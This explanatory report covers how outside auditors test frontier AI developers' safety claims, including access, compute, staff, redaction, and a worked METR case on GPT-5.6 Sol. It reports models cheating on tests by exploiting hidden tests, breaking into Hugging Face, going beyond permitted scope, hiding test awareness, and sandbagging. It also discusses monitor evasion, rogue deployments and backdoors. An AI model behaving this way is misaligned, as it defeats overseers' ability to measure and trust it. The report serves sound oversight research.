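# How outsiders can contest AI developers' safety evidence without equal access, compute or staff

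## Who produces safety evidence, who checks it, and how unequal they are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones. Before releasing a new model, a developer tries to show that the model is acceptably safe by offering safety evidence, which consists of test results, documents and arguments. The developer produces most of this evidence itself, using models, computers and specialists that hardly anyone else has.

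Regulators, courts, customers and campaign groups may all have reason to doubt a developer's safety evidence. To test it they need an external auditor, meaning any person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. In 2026 developers gave a few auditors more access than before. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing before release still depends on companies volunteering access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work for one of the main auditors, told Axios that this means "you have to stay on their good side."

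### What the evidence consists of

Most safety evidence starts with tests, called evaluations. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, consider evaluations the best available tool for judging how safe a model is, but add that readers need to know what each type measures.

A capability test measures what a model can do. In MirrorCode, a test built by the research groups METR and Epoch AI, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Scores on such tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model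 lacks the ability, or only that testers put too little effort into elicitation.

A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold up, including its trained refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the software that monitors its actions. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The result is less damaging to Anthropic because METR also judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the nearest human equivalent of the reasoning text a model writes as it works.

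The developer then writes up the results. A system card is a report, published with a model, that describes the model's tests and safeguards, but it need not argue that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case makes that argument in a structured way, with evidence. For example, it might claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and then set out the tests behind the claim, the assumptions connecting the tests to the claim, and the conditions under which the claim would no longer hold.

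The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how companies decide whether to train a model further or release it. An internal team first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So the company that wants to sell the model also chooses the tests, adds the safeguards and judges the result. The US federal government has so far mostly left this arrangement in place. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself under a voluntary framework.

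### Who does the checking

External auditors come from three places: independent evaluation organisations, governments, and universities or civil society.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent of the independent organisations. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. It studies whether the most advanced AI agents might escape their developers' control, and publishes its findings. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free model access from them. METR lists fifteen reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so every listed report on a closed American model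 had the developer's cooperation.

Commercial firms do similar work. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations, and the defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that much of the existing testing measures little besides performance. He said many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure software, or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request.

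The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a public body that tests frontier models and researches how to test them. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, and the European Union has its AI Office. A government institute has an authority that a charity lacks, but the UK institute has said that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It describes such evaluations as snapshots of capabilities and vulnerabilities, so a developer that reports having passed a government test is claiming more than the testers would.

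Academics and civil-society groups make up the rest. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that he had audited around 30 AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published conditions for outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

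Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the Forum's members and found that the same people sat on different boards and that much of the money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology was one of the few exceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which ran the investigation, replied that he was appointed after the work had ended. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but two auditors who agree may share donors, training and friends, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker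 evidence than agreement between strangers.

### What developers say outsiders are for

Developers do not claim that their own tests are enough. OpenAI says it brings in outside testers to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. But the industry disputes how much internal testing outsiders can replace. The Frontier Model Forum argues, reasonably, that outside assessment complements internal work but does not substitute for it. Internal teams know their systems and how they were built in more depth than any outsider. Outsiders contribute independence, other methods, and specialist knowledge that an AI company may lack, such as a virologist's knowledge of which laboratory step stops an amateur.

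It describes three jobs an outsider may do, which differ greatly in how far they test the developer.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun some tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. Rerunning them properly requires a near-identical version of the model and the full original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often hard to arrange. The assessor may instead examine a test's design, asking, for instance, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Or the assessor may check the whole argument, from results to conclusion, for common errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

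In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods. They may run tests the developer never thought of, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. Of everything on the Forum's list, this comes closest to truly contesting the developer's evidence, but it also takes the most time and skill.

In supplementation, a developer that lacks an expert or is short of staff during a busy period hires an outsider to design or run a test for internal use. This can improve the evidence, but nobody has checked the developer's claims. "External testing" in a system card could refer to any of the three, so readers first need to find out which one it means.

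The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to show beforehand that they can keep it safe. Two security incidents at METR give developers an argument for hesitating to hand over model weights. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys and spent roughly $600,000 of model credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, and that a fault in a public website had exposed unpublished evaluation data. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary by a security specialist, emphasizes both incidents.

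Insiders know more than outsiders partly because they have more access. Their advantage would shrink if outsiders could see more, so the industry cannot justify restricting outsiders' access by that advantage alone. How well an outside check works depends on what the auditor lacks, usually access, compute and staff. The developer's control over what the auditor may publish makes all of these shortages worse.

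### Access

People in the field grade access to a model by how much of its workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, like any customer typing into a chat window. Grey-box access adds some further signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

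If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a black-box tester can record the refusal and reword the question. A grey-box tester can see whether the model came close to answering. A white-box tester can search the activations for signs that the model has the knowledge, or retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses and read its answer. Only the white-box tester can say much about whether the model has that knowledge.

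This scale describes how much outsiders can see of the model, but much safety evidence is about the company. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, addresses this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in its training), shortly before public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. Many of the risks depend on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and on what people do when an alarm goes off. An auditor could have the complete weights and still learn nothing about either. Apollo therefore asks for embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside the company for a time with the same access as an employee. This is far more access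 than the Forum's minimum.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days with a new model where they used to have weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap cuts them off before they can run anything large.

METR had much better access, the best so far, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information on how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier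 projects had needed. Even so, some of the evidence was only the companies' word, including statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

Access has widened again since then. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

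### Compute

Compute is the computing power, or the paid use of a model, that a test consumes. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at a single data centre in Memphis, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. CNBC found the figure in SpaceX's prospectus, as Your AI Reference (2026) reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, citing an audited statement that leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified.

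Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 donation in July 2026 for a compute budget, which would cover about 21 minutes of the Memphis contract. Epoch is among the better-funded independent groups, and also received $22.7 million in October for its general work.

Comparing total compute exaggerates the problem, because a developer uses nearly all its compute to train models and serve customers, and a safety test needs only a small fraction of it. The imbalance matters when settling a dispute requires repeating a test many times. A developer that disputes an outsider's result can rerun the test a thousand times with variations within a week, which an outsider disputing the developer's result usually cannot do.

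Outsiders tend to rely on donations for what they cannot afford. Ottenheimer points out, citing METR's report, that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with roughly $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI. The credits were for an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Outsiders have no such donor for other costs. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where Canal would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

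### Staff

METR had 35 employees in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report carried by the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*. The article also mentioned that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a July open letter on AI risk. Those signatories are only a fraction of the companies' staff, but they outnumber METR's employees by 37 to one.

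In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. This rule of thumb makes the ratio more worrying, since few organisations could staff such a team for one developer, let alone four. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations are equipped for rigorous assessment, and that people who combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology are rare.

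Pay explains some of this. METR advertised a research post in March 2026 at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, a range preserved in Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), and later a computer forensics post at up to $578,583. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but those companies also pay in shares, and METR, as a charity, can offer nothing similar. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, applies to have its shares traded on the Nasdaq exchange.

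Barnes said in the summer that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people, and that it would like several times as many. In an undated forum post, Barnes had put more weight on money, writing that fundraising held back recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Both statements can be true, because METR may have enough donations to pay everyone it can find but not enough to win over people a developer also wants.

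METR's budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to its entry in the charity database Impala, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. It is probably higher now, with 35 people and salaries at these levels. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion between July and September 2026, or $8.2 million roughly every 65 minutes.

### Control over publication

Even an auditor with the necessary access, compute and staff may not be free to report what they found. Developers commonly hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an auditor's report before publication.

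The clearest example comes from one of the most open arrangements yet made, METR's examination in autumn 2026 of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Using that right, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research is close to a set of instructions.

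Even when evidence is redacted for a good reason, readers still cannot check it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to read it. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one. A regulator or judge who reads the published assessment can learn what METR concluded and how sure it was, but has to trust the step from evidence to conclusion, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic's own account without access to the evidence.

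## Breaking a safety claim into parts that can be checked

Outsiders who cannot see all the evidence can still examine how a developer gets from evidence to conclusion, but developers seldom lay out the steps. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. A system card is more likely to contain a sentence such as "the model does not reach our threshold for dangerous capability", which outsiders must break into smaller claims before they can contest it.

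Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. A claim about a threshold is worth splitting further, into six links. The table shows these links for an invented claim about biological weapons.

| Link | Example | What would defeat it | Is public information enough to try? |
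|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Model X does not reach our biological-weapons threshold" | The wording leaves open which version, or which safeguards | Yes, the wording is public |
| Threshold | "Substantial help" to an untrained person | No possible result would count as crossing it | Usually, if the developer publishes its definitions |
| Test | 200 questions about laboratory problems | People who fail the test can still do the dangerous work | Partly. A specialist can judge a description, but rarely sees the questions |
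| Elicitation | Several prompts, web search, no extra training | Another tester gets a much higher score from the same model | Partly. Anyone can try the released model, but only with its safeguards on |
| Scoring | A run passes if the answer matches an expert's | Another defensible rule reverses the result | Rarely. It takes the rules and the records of the runs |
| Inference | The model scored below experts, so it is below the threshold | The score could be right and the conclusion still wrong | Yes, if the developer explains its reasoning |

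If any one step in the argument fails, the claim is unsupported, but it may still be true. Looking for failed steps still suits critics with few resources, because pointing out a gap takes much less work than running a better test.

Outsiders can check the claim, the threshold and the inference by careful reading alone, so it makes sense to start with them. The threshold deserves particular suspicion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) includes setting risk criteria among the field's unsolved problems and finds no stable scientific consensus in the field. If "substantial help" comes without a number or an example, the company decides for itself whether the threshold has been met, and no test result can contradict it.

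### Common defects and how they show

Weak elicitation shows when two testers get very different scores from the same model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. A company benefits from high scores when it launches a product, but from low scores in tests for dangerous abilities. A sceptic should therefore compare the set-up used for the safety test with the one used for the sales material. If the safety test used a plainer harness or fewer tools, its low score is weak evidence.

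A low score can also come from a fault in the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent may fail because the task was ambiguous or the harness was broken. To find out why it failed, somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of the model's runs.

Even a test that runs perfectly may not measure the stated risk. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. A test can also understate what a model can do, for instance when it forbids web searches that a real attacker would make. Anyone who knows the subject can raise this objection from a decent description of the test, without access to the model.

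Thresholds are often defined by comparing a model with people, such as whether it could replace an AI researcher. A score of 60% is not enough to judge that unless people have taken the same test, and the comparison depends on who they were. For its software tests, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the sample exceedingly small and biased. METR (2026) concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. But using slower people makes the tasks look longer and the models more capable, so this particular bias makes a safety claim more cautious.

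Selective reporting is harder to catch, because outsiders cannot see the tests that a company left out. The UK government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* defines it as reporting only a subset of the outcomes that researchers originally measured. One simple check is to compare a system card with the previous model's card and ask about anything that has disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for outside tests of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so readers could easily notice if a later card dropped them. Omissions can have innocent explanations, though. For example, METR left Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 out of its best-known series of measurements, but it lists these omissions and warns that it lacks the capacity to cover every model.

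Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so published test results may come from an earlier checkpoint than the one customers get. METR labels its entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "early", which gives readers a reason to ask what changed afterwards. If a safety claim also covers use inside the company, the released version is not always the right one to test. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If the system card does not identify the version tested, only the developer can provide that information.

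A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave well only during the test. Apollo Research (2026) reports from developers' system cards that the reasoning text of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation that they might be in a test. Testers who can read that text can count such remarks. But Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so a falling count could mean either that models recognise tests less often or that they conceal it better.

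*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) connects this to Goodhart's observation that people start optimising for a metric instead of what it was supposed to track. Cotra has a similar worry that training may simply teach models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. To judge what this large improvement means outside the test, a reader would want to know how many cases there were, whether Astra had trained on similar ones, and how often its reasoning mentioned a test.

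The last common defect is cheating, in which the model gets the right result in a way the testers did not intend. This can make a score almost impossible to interpret.

### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One question was whether the model could fully automate AI research, and so whether it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

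METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human expert when METR predicts that an agent will succeed at it half the time. It is not how long the agent can work by itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the suite of software tasks used in the test, which had grown from 170 to 228. The human times for most tasks come from timed attempts by professionals, and researchers estimate the rest. The agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

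METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to these results, which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success at a task that a human completes in time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the passes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon.

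GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

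| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The figures differ so much because the suite contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR said in March that none took more than 30. If cheating counts as success, the fitted success rate does not fall to one half until 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task, where no data constrain it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same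 person in boots. Discarding the cheating runs doesn't help much either, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The confidence intervals do not capture the uncertainty about how to score cheating. METR calculates them by resampling its tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve, which shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs, but it uses the same scoring rule throughout. Both rival estimates can therefore lie above 40 hours, the top of the first interval. Changing the rule on cheating multiplies GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by about 24, a far larger effect than that of other choices in the analysis. METR found in March that reasonable alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7.

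METR concluded that none of the three numbers robustly measured the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

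This is a sensible judgement, but the time horizon no longer supports it. In November 2025, METR based its argument that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement partly on a usable measurement, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the support came from the developer, and a trend cannot rule out that a model will depart from it. A critic of METR's conclusion would do better to ask for those benchmark scores and an explanation of how OpenAI obtained them than to dispute the 11.3-hour figure.

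METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed incidents of misbehaviour during internal use and told METR about them, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. However, these incidents would not include misbehaviour that a model had hidden well. METR acknowledges this, and says it could become more concerned about a future model with far fewer visible faults.

To settle which of the three numbers is right, the parties would need the scoring rules, the task instructions and the transcripts of the suspicious runs. With those they could check whether the instructions forbade what the model did, and whether METR had missed other cheating. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because all three numbers come from the same runs. METR usually checks runs this way already, with software and staff flagging runs and several people then reviewing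 them. Repeating the review would take skilled readers but very little compute.

Outsiders can also refit the curve with few resources, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. But METR keeps most of the tasks private, so outsiders cannot compare a model's behavior on those tasks with the instructions it received.

People could still dispute the rule that counts cheating as failure. It makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as set. Someone more worried about hacking could object that finding an exploit takes skill, which a failing score hides. That skill would need its own test, because it is a different ability from the one the time horizon measures.

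METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. Testing this would require compute to run the tasks again with different wording. A better measurement would also need longer tasks and people to time on them. The difficulty has persisted beyond this model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

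### What a report has to state

In September 2026 the heads of frontier developers promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The Washington think tank Brookings responded with an article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), about how to make sure that the evaluation results are useful. Access lets an auditor find things out, but readers of the report can weigh only what the auditor writes down.

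An auditor has to report which claim they examined, on which version of the model, with what access, time and compute, and by what method and scoring rule. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary based on interviews, published research and existing governance frameworks. The card would record who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the method, the resources available, the safeguards for the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review. Without this context, even a technically rigorous evaluation may offer little insight if the reporting is selective or unclear.

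The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for openness about methods, findings, access and terms. It says evaluators should be free to share where they disagree with one another or with company staff. These disagreements are especially useful to a critic, because a disagreement between two people who have seen the evidence shows which part of the safety claim is weak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

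METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well by these standards. METR identifies the checkpoint, lists what OpenAI provided (including the model's raw reasoning text), gives the result under all three scoring rules, and discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the text. The report's summary omits how long METR had the model and how much compute it used, which an audit card would record.

The same report is also good evidence for Brookings' warning. METR had the final checkpoint and the raw reasoning but still could not get a measurement it trusted. If it had followed its usual rule and published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have seen a precise-looking number from a well-placed auditor without knowing that it depended on one scoring decision.

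Access still matters, because good reporting cannot make up for evidence that the auditor never saw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. Some questions cannot be answered at all without enough access. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are simply learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

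An auditor could truthfully fill in every heading of an audit card for a test that measures the wrong thing, and the tidy format might even make the test seem more credible than it is. Some details also have to stay secret, because developers can train on published questions and the details of a biological test might help people who want to cause harm. A card can still record that the secret material exists and who has examined it, so that a court or regulator knows what to ask for.

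The card describes the check, but the more basic problem may be the claim being checked. Cotra thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with developers' safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. That would not supply the missing science, but it would make a company commit to a claim that could turn out to be wrong. An auditor should ask for the claim in writing before negotiating access, because the claim determines how much access the check needs.

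## Deciding how much access to the model a check needs

Until 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced models worked almost entirely with black-box access, and parts of the industry wanted to keep it that way. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and described what auditors were missing.

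A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. These guesses have often missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on some other behaviour). The tester also can't study the model apart from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test in advance can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

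White-box access gives the auditor better tools. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, let the auditor's software search for a prompt that makes the model fail. The prompts it finds often look like gibberish, so a human tester would probably never type them. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) can also undo most of its safety training, sometimes with just a few harmful examples.

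Queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can prove that none does. Suppose a tester sends $n$ randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure. The true failure rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that handles 3,000 test prompts without failing could still have a failure rate as high as one in a thousand. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones the tester drew, and an attacker will try other kinds.

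This asymmetry helps critics. A single conversation in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent refutes the claim that it never does, and a customer account may be enough to get one. Confirming the claim takes much more. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor could read many conversations without finding any sycophancy, even if the model is sycophantic in others. Stronger evidence against sycophancy would be that no classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model can hardly pander to a preference that its activations don't encode.

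In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil rejected all five of the paper's objections to black-box methods. O'Neil thinks an audit has to establish whether a system is harming people, and that finding out why is the engineers' job. Instead of inventing prompts, O'Neil uses all the available records of how a system treated real people. This works well for an algorithm that has been sorting job applications for years, but it doesn't help with an unreleased model, which has no such records, or with a harm that must not happen even once.

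Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a position in between. They considered black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and left open when an auditor needs more.

### Auditing games

Casper and colleagues argued from existing research and did not compare auditors with different access. Researchers can make that comparison with an auditing game, in which they plant a secret behaviour in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is.

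Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed had only API access, the black-box access that a customer's software gets. Access to the weights and training data led to success, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

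The game suggests that access matters, but with only one API team, the failure could reflect the team's members as much as their access. Because weights and training data came together, we also can't tell which mattered more. The distinction matters to auditors because a developer may be more willing to share one than the other.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the game could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in 56 versions of an open model and trained the versions not to disclose them. The agent questioned each version, then made ten guesses at what had been planted, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

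The most effective tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied scraps of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target model's activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to steer the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

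More access does not automatically make a better audit. But the black-box tools in AuditBench let the user drop the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow either, so an auditor has to ask for those functions. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often neglected a tool or failed to tell a useful signal from noise. A skilled researcher might get more out of the same activations.

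Auditing games also have weaknesses as evidence. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The game had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method would work. Several white-box methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether tools that find planted behaviours would also find ones that arise by themselves, since researchers usually plant the secret behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training.

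### What an auditor can trade for access

Each of these games compared a few fixed sets of tools. Goyal and colleagues instead varied access, data and compute together to find out to what extent having more of one can make up for having less of another.

Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer the audit question. The lowest level of access is the model's final output. The next level adds the numerical scores behind that output, and further levels add the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. Data means the number of queries or transcripts, and compute means the size of the probe. The researchers trained probes 64 times for each combination of access, data and compute, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. These curves show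 where an auditor could make up for having less of one resource by using more of another.

The first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$, and $A$ is that person's group. Using a larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. Raising the number of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone, and the main problem is sampling error. In a plain comparison of averages, sampling error shrinks with the square root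 of the number of queries, so going from 4 queries to 100 cuts it to about a fifth.

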